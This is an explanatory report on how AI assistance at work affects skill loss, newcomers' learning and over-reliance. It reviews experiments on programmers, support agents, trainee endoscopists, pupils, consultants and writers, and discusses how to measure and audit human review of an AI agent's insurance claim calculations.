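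The claims handler could probably let go of her skill at working out depreciation on a carpet, since she can look up the method if the system is down for a day. She needs to keep her ability to spot a padded repair estimate, because her checks on the agent depend on it. She also needs to know which steps the agent carries out, since the accountants' worst trouble came from a task they didn't know anyone had to do.

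Keeping even these skills takes time, and it is up to the employer to decide how much skill loss to tolerate. The accountants' manager was frustrated that the firm had dropped the software without an equal replacement, but he thought his staff now understood their figures better and would be quicker to question a wrong one. He also thought that profit margins in accounting were too thin for the firm to keep doing the work by hand.

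## Do newcomers still learn the job when AI helps them do it?

A trainee who joins the claims department after the AI agent arrives may never settle a claim without it. Her risk is never-skilling, which means failing to learn a skill in the first place rather than losing one she had. In the most direct experiment on this risk, software developers who learned a new tool with an AI assistant understood the tool less well than developers who learned it without one. But call-centre agents and trainee doctors who worked with AI for longer seem to have picked up skills from it. Whether newcomers learn from AI help seems to depend mostly on which part of the work they still do themselves.

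Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling. A hospital can compare an experienced doctor with her own record from before the AI, but a trainee has no such record. The hospital would have to compare the trainee with similar newcomers who learned without the AI, and there may be none.

### Big gains in output, few mistakes to learn from

AI raises newcomers' output more than anyone else's. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (*Generative AI at Work*, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, but the weakest fifth resolved 36% more and the strongest fifth's rate hardly changed. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar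 pattern from a randomised experiment at the e-commerce company Alibaba, where customers' ratings rose most for the lowest-rated staff. Ratings fell for the highest-rated staff, and their customers were more likely to return with the same problem.

These gains can't show that newcomers are learning faster, because the agents had the assistant at the time. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people systematically did better with AI than they did on their own afterwards.

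*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) draws on research on learning. Conditions that make a task harder to learn can make the lesson last longer and carry over to new cases, so an AI that makes the task easier may remove the difficulty that would have taught the learner. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of a patient with chest pain. In US emergency departments, only about 5% of such patients have acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, and more than half have a problem outside the heart. A junior doctor learns to tell these causes apart by making her own first list of possibilities. If an AI makes the list every time, she practises only comparing the items on it.

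Greengrass adds that the risk may be greatest in ambiguous cases, because doctors get the most AI help with those. A trainee may also accept the AI's errors and remember them as facts, which he calls mis-skilling.

Much of this is still theory. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, a May 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* warned of never-skilling among medical trainees but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence from medical training. The most direct evidence comes from programming.

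### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly gave half the developers a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone could search the web and read the same instructions. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, one of them a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Then they took a 14-question quiz without AI.

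The quiz covered debugging (working out why code fails), reading code, and the concepts behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, partly because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. The quiz therefore focused on the skills a person needs to check AI-written code.

Developers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in a hundred experiments. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the true effect could be small or very large.

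People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. The comparison probably understates the time saved, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it.

The median developer without AI ran into three errors, and the median developer with it ran into one. Many errors were typing slips, but others concerned Trio itself. For example, Python issues a warning if a programmer sets up a background operation and never waits for its result. Fixing this requires understanding how Trio handles such operations, which the quiz also tested. Quiz scores differed most on debugging and least on reading code, which both groups had done during the task. This is consistent with people learning from errors, but Shen and Tamkin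 had not planned to break the scores down by question type, and they did not randomly assign anyone to make more errors.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Those who worked without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The experiment is therefore about anyone learning something unfamiliar, such as an experienced claims handler moving from home insurance to commercial policies.

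The developers seem to have had some idea of how much they had learned. Those without AI rated their learning higher, and some with AI wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they said this after the quiz, which had just tested them on things they might not know. A trainee at work takes no such quiz, so she may not notice the gaps.

Shen and Tamkin paid every participant a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged some to copy. They tested participants within minutes, so we don't know whether the gap would have closed after another month of using Trio. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 chat model that responded only when prompted, whereas today's coding agents can write, run and correct a whole program. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because people have to do even less, but they did not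 test one.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted those who had the assistant into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | 4 | Had the AI write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | 4 | Began with a question or two, then handed everything over | 22 min | 35% |
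| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | Repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | 3 | Asked for code together with an explanation of it | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | 2 | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 min | 86% |

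The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69%, about the same as developers without AI, while the 12 in the top three averaged 33%. So the whole loss came from about half of the people who had the assistant.

The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the evidence doesn't show that newcomers will learn as long as they ask for explanations. The four who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, which suggests that they were struggling anyway. The 86% figure comes from two people. Anthropic notes that its analysis does not establish a causal link between the patterns of use and the scores.

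People who retyped the AI's code by hand took about as long as developers without AI, but did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it. This comparison has the same weakness, but it suggests that people learn little from spending time on a task unless they also think about it. Better evidence comes from the essay experiment in China, where people assigned to copy the AI's text wrote worse afterwards, while those assigned to outline their own position first did not.

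### Call-centre agents during outages

AI can also teach. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School told the medical publisher JMIR that it can show students far more cases than any one hospital could and give them instant feedback. The best workplace evidence for learning comes from the customer-support agents, who kept their extra speed during assistant outages lasting from a few minutes to a few hours.

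Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during these outages, agents finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got the assistant. Agents who had used it for a month were hardly faster than before, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. This is what one would expect if they were gradually learning from the suggestions.

The gains came from agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month. Those who mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after having access to them for a long time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. An agent might discover, for example, that customers like it when she recaps the problem.

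This seems to contradict the programming experiment, in which the people who relied most on the AI learned least. But support agents who accept a suggestion still have to read it, decide whether to send it and deal with the reply. The agents also still wrote replies themselves, because the assistant offered nothing in 30% to 40% of chats and they used on average only 38% of the suggestions they got. Their earlier training had also been limited, since managers reviewed a few chats a week and often told agents to be quicker without explaining how.

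The outage results are uncertain. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. Chats were 10% to 15% shorter with the assistant than before agents had it, but they were shorter still during outages. That is odd if the assistant saves time, and it may mean that the chats during outages were easier. The researchers also could not tell which individual chats had solved the customer's problem, so some of the quick ones may have been handled poorly.

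### Trainee doctors who learned with AI

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors at one Polish centre who had recently learned to do colonoscopies. Three had trained with software that draws a box around possible polyps, and three without it. Each did at least 500 supervised examinations. The researchers then looked at each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI after training.

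The doctors who had trained with the software found at least one adenoma in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more serrated lesions (12.5% against 7.1%). In Poland, by contrast, experienced doctors' unaided detection fell after AI was introduced. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned to look carefully by using the software, because it often flags harmless spots that they have to inspect to rule out polyps. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, although this time was missing for 38% of examinations.

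The study had 6,000 patients, but the result is weaker than that number implies because the comparison is between three doctors and three others. The published interval for the gap in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, treats the patients as the sample. Adenoma detection rates among trainees elsewhere have ranged from 14% to 36%. If doctors' rates typically differ from the average by about 5 points, two groups of three would typically differ by about 4 points through luck alone (5 × √(2/3) ≈ 4.1). The doctors also had different mentors, and the researchers had no record of how well they did during training. The study is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it can't establish that the software made the doctors better.

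### Pupils with answers, pupils with hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment comparing forms of help for nearly 1,000 high-school pupils practising mathematics in Turkey. One group had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and drew on material from teachers. The third had only textbooks and other traditional resources, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

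An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that, in practice sessions, pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor mostly avoided this harm, but despite their large gains in practice, they did not get better grades than pupils who had never had AI.

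Most pupils with GPT Base asked it for the answer, and GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some of the harm may therefore have come from copying wrong methods. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove that cause. Some harm would probably remain, though, since Liu and colleagues found that people solved fewer fraction problems alone after using an AI that already had the correct solutions. The Turkish experiment can't separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of being given answers, because GPT Tutor both gave hints and had the teachers' material to keep it accurate.

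### Consultants doing data science

The claims trainee might look competent at work she has never learned. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues created this situation at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024. They asked consultants, most of whom had little or no coding experience, to do data-science tasks such as cleaning two sets of customer records with Python. One group had ChatGPT and some training in it, while the other had training in using Google and the websites where programmers look for help. They designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not finish them alone.

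Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49, 20 and 18 percentage points higher on the three tasks than those without it. On the coding task, the ChatGPT group came within 14 points of the firm's own data scientists, while the other group scored 63 points below them. Both groups then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT and did equally well. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

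Equal scores are not evidence that ChatGPT did harm, and they are only weak evidence that it taught nothing. A test of five questions could easily miss a modest gain, and one of the five asked for the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, which many consultants would have known already. Still, a manager who saw only the finished work would have thought some of these consultants could code.

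### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the AI gave learners, how long they used it, and how closely the later test resembled what they had practised.

| Learners | What the AI gave them | Time with it | Test without AI | Result, compared with learning or working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (Shen and Tamkin) | Explanations or finished code, as they chose | Up to 35 minutes | Quiz on concepts and debugging | Worse |
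| Consultants (Wiles and colleagues) | Help with tasks it could not finish alone | Up to three hours | Five technical questions | Same |
| Pupils with GPT Base (Bastani and colleagues) | Answers, about half of them wrong | About 15% of the course | Similar problems | Worse |
| Pupils with GPT Tutor (Bastani and colleagues) | Hints | About 15% of the course | Similar problems | About the same |
| Support agents (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Suggested replies | Months | The same job, during outages | Faster |
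| Trainee endoscopists (Orzeszko and colleagues) | Boxes around possible polyps | At least 500 examinations | The same job | Better |

Length of use alone doesn't seem to explain why some groups improved. The two groups that improved had used AI for longest, but the pupils with GPT Base practised with it for a good part of their course and still did worse. In the trial with patent lawyers, juniors who used a drafting tool for three months showed no average gain in their unaided work. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools studies of university students, found no reliable difference between shorter and longer use. Months of use may still be necessary for some skills.

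The choice of test explains part of the difference. Support agents and endoscopists did the same work with and without AI, so any habit they had formed could help them. The developers took a quiz on ideas they didn't need to understand to finish their programs. But the pupils' test resembled their practice, and the GPT Base group still did worse on it.

The results best fit the explanation that learning depends on the kind of help AI gives. An endoscopist who sees a box on the screen still has to steer the camera and judge the spot, and a support agent still has to run the conversation. A pupil who copies an answer skips the work the exam will test. This explanation also fits the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, who still did better a week after using AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that the gains came mainly from students who had used the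 AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

This account is still tentative because the undergraduates, like the developers, chose how to use the AI. Of the studies in the table, only the school experiment randomly assigned different kinds of help. The others also differ in subject, learners and the AI used.

If the account is right, the trainee claims handler will learn some parts of her job and not others. She reads dozens of competent letters a day and sees how customers answer them, so her own letters may well improve, as the support agents' chats seem to have done. She is much less likely to learn to spot a padded repair estimate, because the AI agent corrects the sum before the file reaches her. She has no chance to miss one and later find out what it cost.

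## When does relying on AI become relying on it too much?

A claims handler who can't spot a padded repair estimate will approve some of the wrong payouts her AI agent proposes. Her department can't count these mistakes from its ordinary records, because they contain only the amounts she approved and don't identify which were wrong.

### Two rates

The over-reliance rate is the share of the wrong AI outputs a person sees that she accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of the right ones that she rejects. Suppose the handler reviews 100 proposed sums, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Her over-reliance rate is the number of wrong sums she accepts divided by 20, and her under-reliance rate is the number of right sums she rejects divided by 80.

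| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right sums | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong sums | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| All sums | 90 | 10 | 100 |

She accepts 90% of the AI's files. She rejects 4 of the 80 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 5%, and accepts 14 of the 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 70%. Because she sends back one file in ten, she may look careful to her manager, even though she misses most of the errors.

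The acceptance rate measures neither kind of mistake. A colleague who accepted all 80 right sums and 10 of the wrong ones would also have a rate of 90%, with no under-reliance and 50% over-reliance. Someone who approved nine files in ten without reading them would have the same acceptance rate but, on average, 90% over-reliance. The acceptance rate also changes with the AI's accuracy. If the agent improved until 95 sums in 100 were right and the handler stayed as careful as before, she would accept about 94 of the 100, and her manager might conclude that she had become less careful.

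Researchers often measure reliance by whether people accept the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing the AI's. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses the agreement rate to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny.

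*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes another common measure, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's. If the handler first thinks a claim is worth £4,000, sees the agent's £5,000 and settles on £4,800, she has moved 80% of the way. That is good judgement if the damage cost £5,000 but poor judgement if it cost £4,000.

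Ratings of trust don't measure reliance. A person can trust a system because it usually agrees with her, or distrust it but use it all day because her employer requires it. Raees and Papangelis therefore separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is something people do.

### Errors the reviewer would have made anyway

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance more narrowly, as trusting the AI's advice when you would have made a better decision on your own. By this definition, a handler who accepts a wrong sum is not over-relying if she would also have got it wrong herself. The 70% in the example mixes errors she missed because she deferred to the AI with errors she lacked the skill to catch. An employer should want to know which are which, since training would help with a lack of skill but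 might do little for a reviewer who has stopped looking.

To separate them, researchers ask people to decide first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis worked this way. Suppose the handler first worked out for herself the 20 sums the agent got wrong, and got 12 of them right. If she then accepted the agent's figure in all 8 cases she had got wrong and in 6 of the 12 she had got right, her over-reliance rate would still be 70%, but she would have given up a right answer in only 6 of those 12 cases.

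Asking people to decide before they see the agent's answer also changes the job. A handler who has already worked out a sum herself may be harder to sway than one who opens a file with the agent's sum filled in, so an experiment of this kind could understate how much people defer at work.

The choice of denominator can also mislead. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, counts cases in which the person's own estimate was right, the AI was wrong and the final answer was wrong, and divides them by all the estimates people made with AI. For the handler, that would be 6 out of 100, or 6%. If the agent's errors fell from 20 in 100 to 5 and her behaviour stayed the same, the figure would drop to 1.5%. This is a fair measure of how often deference causes errors, but it can't show whether she has become more or less willing to defer.

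### Why rare errors call for planted ones

The handler's 70% rests on only 20 wrong sums, so it is imprecise. The 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.20,

which means that her true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 81 wrong sums. The better the agent, the more files she has to review before she has seen that many.

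| Share of proposed sums that are wrong | Files needed to include 81 wrong sums | Working days at 40 files a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 405 | 10 |
| 5% | 1,620 | 41 |
| 1% | 8,100 | 203 |
| 0.1% | 81,000 | 2,025 (about nine years) |

Someone would also have to carefully settle every one of those files again to find out which sums were wrong. Over-reliance is therefore hardest to measure when the AI is very good, which is also when reviewers have the most reason to stop checking its work.

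An employer can avoid the problem by planting errors. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill, which tests whether a person can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. They consider its use among healthcare professionals and argue that it should become standard practice in managing risk. Because the employer knows which sums are wrong, 81 planted errors give an equally precise estimate of how often handlers catch mistakes whether the agent fails once in five files or once in a thousand. If 81 handlers receive one error each, the employer learns the department's overall rate but almost nothing about any one handler.

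A drill is useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones and the reviewers are no more alert than usual. Staff who know about the drill may look harder. Researchers designing a workplace study also need to consider whether it is fair to test employees this way.

### What reviewers did in a large experiment

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used planted errors to study 2,784 people recruited and paid online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each beside a figure for the company's greenhouse-gas emissions that was attributed to an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. They call accepting a wrong figure "undercorrection" and rejecting a right one "overcorrection", so their rates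 of undercorrection and overcorrection are the over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Some participants who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three figures were correct for some participants and wrong for others. The researchers also told half the participants that the most accurate 10% would get a £0.75 bonus.

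People who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took. The extra work seems to have made people more likely to accept the figure they were shown, without making them worse judges overall. That would matter to an insurer that loses more from a missed error than from a needless correction. If a claims handler can approve a sum with one click but must enter a new figure and a reason to reject it, her employer is probably making her more likely to accept errors in the same way.

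Neither the bonus nor the early errors had a meaningful effect. Three wrong answers in a row did not make people noticeably more suspicious of later ones. The bonus was small and most participants could not win it, so a larger reward might have done more, though lack of effort may not have been the problem.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. An employer whose drills planted only swapped digits would therefore overestimate how well its staff review. A padded repair estimate is more like the errors of definition, since every figure in it may be legible and correctly copied.

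People spent an average of 54 seconds on each table when the figure was wrong and 55 when it was right, although those who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors. Logging how long the handler keeps a file open would therefore be a poor way to tell whether she had noticed anything.

Participants' attitudes predicted their behaviour better than their age or sex did. Some of them had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with more favourable views let more errors through and were less accurate. The researchers could not assign people an attitude, so something else about these participants may explain the difference.

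There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to office work. More than half the scored figures were wrong, which would be an unacceptable error rate for a product in use. The participants had no special knowledge of emissions accounting. No one did the task without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors people would have made alone.

Professionals may be less likely to rely too much on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all gave experts a task that matched their jobs. Studies that did find the bias with experts and realistic tasks had much weaker evidence for it. People who know the work and care about the result can presumably check the AI's output and have a reason to. But 20 of the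 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people, so there is little evidence on how much difference expertise makes.

### What workers say about their own checking

Unlike Beck and colleagues, who recorded what people did, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had to rely on workers' descriptions of themselves in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a study of real jobs. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. Respondents reported thinking critically, which could mean setting a clear goal, refining the request or checking the answer, in 59% of the examples.

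Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do the task and that they could do it themselves. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69), and each extra point of self-confidence with about 30% higher odds (0.26). Lee and colleagues do not claim that confidence caused these differences.

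Lee and colleagues' results fit those of Beck and colleagues, whose more enthusiastic participants missed more errors. But the survey did not measure over-reliance, because nobody recorded whether the AI's answers were right. A person who accepts a correct summary without thinking loses nothing on that occasion. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some respondents confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically, especially when they were happy with the AI's output. A handler who wrongly believes she can spot a padded estimate might also report plenty of careful checking.

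The survey is more useful for the reasons people gave for not checking. Some respondents considered the task trivial or trusted the AI with it. Forty-four said they lacked time, including a sales representative who risked losing the job by missing a daily quota. Fifty-eight said the AI's answers were hard to check, for example because they did not know the subject. A few thought checking was somebody else's responsibility, like the marketing writer whose colleagues verified and rewrote the copy. That arrangement works as long as the colleagues know that nobody has checked before them.

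An over-reliance rate of 70% could come from a lack of knowledge or a lack of time. Training would help people who don't know the subject, but it would not give the sales representative more time.

### Reviewing work that an agent has done

The reliance rates are defined for an AI that gives one answer, right or wrong. An agent that completes a whole task makes many choices along the way, and the reviewer sees mainly the result. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of its finished tasks will contain an error (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). A reviewer who is asked only to accept or reject the whole task has to find the faulty step herself. An employer could adapt the over-reliance rate by planting errors in particular steps and measuring the share that reviewers miss.

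*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) describes people in a similar position. The researchers followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada who spent a semester building web applications in teams and were encouraged to use AI. They ran three surveys, then held four focus groups with eight of the teams. Some students described handing over more and more of the work until they were stuck with a program they had produced but could not understand.

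One student recalled the AI changing so many things at once that it was hard to tell whether it was on the right track. Another said that when the AI simply completes a task, "you don't actually see the issues with that design". When asked what they did with information they couldn't check, one student said they would try to keep going, another said "Cross your fingers", and four more nodded. Some students who wanted a second opinion asked a different AI model.

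Students often described their reliance inaccurately. Across the focus groups, they denied letting AI decide the structure of their programs, but one had asked it which files the system needed and what to put in them, which largely determines the structure. The surveys' multiple-choice questions showed little sign of trouble, since almost everyone agreed that AI saved time or helped the team reach its goals. The accounts of surrender to AI came from the open questions and group discussions. If an employer asks staff only whether the agent is useful, those who can no longer judge its work may still say yes.

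Students who had relied heavily on the AI also described losing interest and said the work felt empty and not their own. Cassee and colleagues interpret this through self-determination theory, suggesting that deadlines the students could not control undermined their autonomy, and that working beside an AI that seemed to know more than they did undermined their sense of competence. The researchers did not measure either need with a questionnaire, and they note that the project was so large and open-ended that it might have overwhelmed some students anyway.

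Some people kept their judgement, and others recovered it. One team had let the AI write nearly everything until, in a member's words, the approach "failed spectacularly". The whole team then spent three hours watching tutorials on the software framework they were using, and afterwards they felt able to see where the AI's code fell short. Others said looser deadlines had given them time to look things up for themselves. Nobody tested whether their judgement had improved.

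The focus groups can't show how common any of this is. Students spoke from memory and in front of their teammates, and the researchers left out teams with serious internal conflict. The students were also still learning, whereas a claims handler with fifteen years' experience already knows what a sound settlement looks like. Experience may not protect people from losing interest, though. Cassee and colleagues mention a programmer with 19 years' experience who said in a widely watched video in August 2026 that coding with agents had created "apathy towards the work and the software". That is one person's account, but reviewers who become apathetic are unlikely to look hard for faults.

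### Is it a mistake to follow a system that is better than you?

One of the students gave a reasonable argument for her team's deference. "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did," she said. If an adviser is right more often than you are, and you can't tell which of its answers are wrong, you will do best by accepting all of them, even though your over-reliance rate will then be 100%.

In the claims example, suppose the handler replaces every wrong sum she rejects with the right one, and every right sum she rejects with a wrong one. If the agent gets 80 sums in 100 right, she corrects 6 of the 20 wrong sums and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, so 82 are right at the end, slightly more than the agent gets alone. If the agent gets 95 right and she rejects sums at the same rates, she corrects 1.5 on average and spoils nearly 5, leaving fewer than 92 right. At these rates, her review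 lowers accuracy once the agent is right more than about 86% of the time.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. When the people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations.

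Two of the tasks they describe illustrate the pattern. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a lot since, so they must now be better than people at many more tasks.

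Someone has to notice when an AI agent fails, and a person who accepts all its work can't. Suppose a software update raises the share of sums the agent gets wrong from 5% to 20%. A handler who reviews 40 files a day and catches 30% of the errors would go from finding about three a week to about twelve, and would probably ask what had gone wrong. A handler who accepts every sum would find none either way. Accepting everything was sensible only because the agent was accurate, and she would have no way of learning that this had changed.

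The argument for deferring to the agent holds for an individual file if the agent is better than the handler at files of that kind and missed errors do about as much harm as needless corrections. The argument is weaker if one missed error does far more harm than several needless corrections. It fails when the handler knows something the agent doesn't, such as what the customer told her on the phone that morning.

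The reply holds for the department as a whole, but it does not require every handler to doubt every sum. A few skilled people could detect the bad update by re-settling a random sample of files, and they might do it better than many reviewers who each look briefly at everything. They would need to keep the skill that Hunter and colleagues propose to test, which people may lose if they stop using it.

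An insurer need not worry about an over-reliance rate of 70% on routine claims if it has such auditors and has told its handlers to trust the agent on those claims. But if it has no auditors and tells its customers that a person reviews every decision, the same rate means that the review misses seven in ten of the agent's errors.

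## Which ways of dividing the work protect motivation and skill?

An insurer whose claims handlers miss most of its AI agent's errors can change who does which part of a claim. The handler might decide what the policy covers before the agent calculates the payout, or settle the difficult claims herself and leave the agent the simple ones. Such changes can help only if at least some of the harm comes from how employers introduce AI rather than from AI itself. Experiments suggest that the division of work affects how people feel about their work, but few have tested whether it also preserves their ability to do it without AI.

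### Does AI carry a cost of its own?

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in the US and the UK. People reported less intrinsic motivation for creative work they did with AI than for work they did alone. They also felt more guilt, shame and disgust, and thought the work expressed them less. But "AI-assisted" can mean anything from asking for a synonym to accepting a whole draft, so we can't tell from an average difference whether a better way of dividing the work would remove these effects.

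People may also dislike AI when a person works alongside it. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge descriptions of workplaces that differed only in who monitored safety. They expected less satisfaction and meaning where AI did the monitoring, either alone or with human supervisors, than where supervisors did it alone. But the respondents were only imagining these jobs, and a system that watches workers is different from one that helps them.

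*Human-centered design of artificial intelligence as the key to motivation and acceptance* (Bentler, Aksu and Maier, 2026) gives more weight to design. It reports a German experiment that presented 231 people with an AI that schedules staff, in either a version designed around workers' needs or one that paid those needs little attention. The first version led to higher work motivation, job satisfaction, well-being and attachment to the employer. Felt autonomy and the system's perceived usefulness each explained part of the gain. Bentler and colleagues conclude that employers win acceptance mainly by adapting the AI to staff, not by training staff. The experiment can't support that conclusion about training, because it only compared two versions of the software.

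AI could therefore do some harm however the work is divided, yet do much less under one division than another. The best way to find out how much the division matters is to give everyone the same AI and vary who does what.

### Three ways to write a story

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of dividing a writing task between students and AI. On the first day, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI. On the second, each wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5, and the researchers randomly assigned how they would work with it. In "Human Confirmation", the AI came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited, and the student could only accept or reject the result. In "Human Creativity", the student wrote the idea and outline alone, and the AI drafted and edited. In "Copilot", student and AI worked together at every stage.

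The table gives the main results. The quality figures use a scale from 1 to 7 and are each group's change from the first day to the second, relative to the Copilot group's change. The similarity scores measure how much the stories within a group resembled one another, so lower scores mean more variety.

| | Human Confirmation | Human Creativity | Copilot | First day, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
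| Total time | Similar | Similar | Similar | Longer |
| Change in quality, relative to Copilot | −0.43 | −0.16 (could be chance) | 0 | |
| Similarity in content | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Similarity in genre | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Students reported spending 36% less time overall on the second day and 69% less on drafting, but more on editing. Some of the saving may have come from practice, since everyone had written a story the day before. Students who planned their own stories spent more time on the outline and saved more on the draft, so keeping the creative part took them no extra time overall.

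Stories in the Human Confirmation group were less interesting than the same students' unaided stories (4.72 against 4.96). Students who had written well without AI lost the most from this design compared with the other two. Each story mixed more genres, but the stories were more alike as a group, apparently because the AI influenced different writers in the same way.

Students in this group were also less satisfied than the others on the second day, and rated the AI's help lower even though they credited it with more of the story. Their rating of how flexible the process was fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7. This evidence is weaker than the result for quality, because the difference between the groups' changes in flexibility could be due to chance. Essays that students wrote afterwards add some support. In them, students in the Human Confirmation group expressed less pride and a weaker sense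 of partnership with the AI, and one felt "super removed from the content of the story".

Hosanagar and Ahn think Human Confirmation did worst because it took away the early choices, which settle what a story is about. 80% of the Human Confirmation group wrote in their essays that the AI had supplied the first idea, while 78% of the Human Creativity group wrote that they had supplied it themselves. The groups hardly differed in how they used AI for drafting. Human Creativity and Copilot were similar on pride and partnership, so having some real control may matter more than the stage at which people have it.

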